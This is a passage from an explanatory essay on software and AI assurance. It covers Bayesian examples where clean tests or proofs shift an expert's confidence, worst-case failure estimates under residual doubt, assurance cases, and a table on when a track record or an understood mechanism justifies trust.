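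In another example, 10,006 clean tests raise an expert's confidence from 80 to 99.96 percent, and a successful proof then lowers it to 96.7 percent. The expert believes that only about one system in a hundred is completely free of faults, so a proof against the right specification would rarely succeed. In the model, a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds. Success is therefore over a hundred times more likely if the specification is wrong, and it raises her probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04 to 3.7 percent.

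Littlewood and Wright found these examples by searching for surprising numbers. They concede that some of the numbers are unlikely to match any real expert's beliefs, and leave open whether such reversals happen in practice. They found no example in which adding clean tests to a helpful proof lowered confidence. But the reasoning applies to any inspection that comes out clean more often than expected. If most AI models of some kind have hidden faults, and a new method finds none in any of them, the method probably can't detect those faults.

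Engineers can reduce shared mistakes by giving the same evidence to separate teams that do not communicate, or by designing a simple second argument to cover the known weaknesses of the main one. Similarly, AI developers could have one group write a model's tests and another choose the examples for studying its mechanism.

Remaining doubt about a system's failure rate can matter more than the rate itself. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider an expert who is confident of a claim but not certain. Suppose she is 99 percent confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, but has no idea how often it fails if she is wrong. In the worst case it would then fail every time, so the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or about 1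 percent, which is a thousand times the rate she is confident of.

Engineers still disagree about how to calculate such figures. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) treat probability as one of four ways to judge a safety argument, along with checking its logic, trying to refute it, and listing the risks that remain. In 2025 they proposed a new method for calculating the probabilities, based on how an argument divides its main claim into smaller ones.

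### Which ground carries the weight

The record and the mechanism contribute different amounts to trust in a source, depending on how familiar the cases are and how much of the mechanism people understand. Familiarity and understanding are both matters of degree, so the divisions in this table are rough.

| Account of the mechanism | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Either ground is enough: the column program on four-digit sums | The mechanism, if nothing disturbs it: the column program on ten-digit sums |
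| Partial | The record, with the account showing where to make exceptions: aspirin after a stroke, once a scan has ruled out a burst artery | The account, as far as its forecasts have a record on such cases: hierarchical heads in the bracket networks |
| Absent | The record: lithium for unstable mood | Neither, until somebody checks some of the new cases: Epic's sepsis formula in a new hospital |
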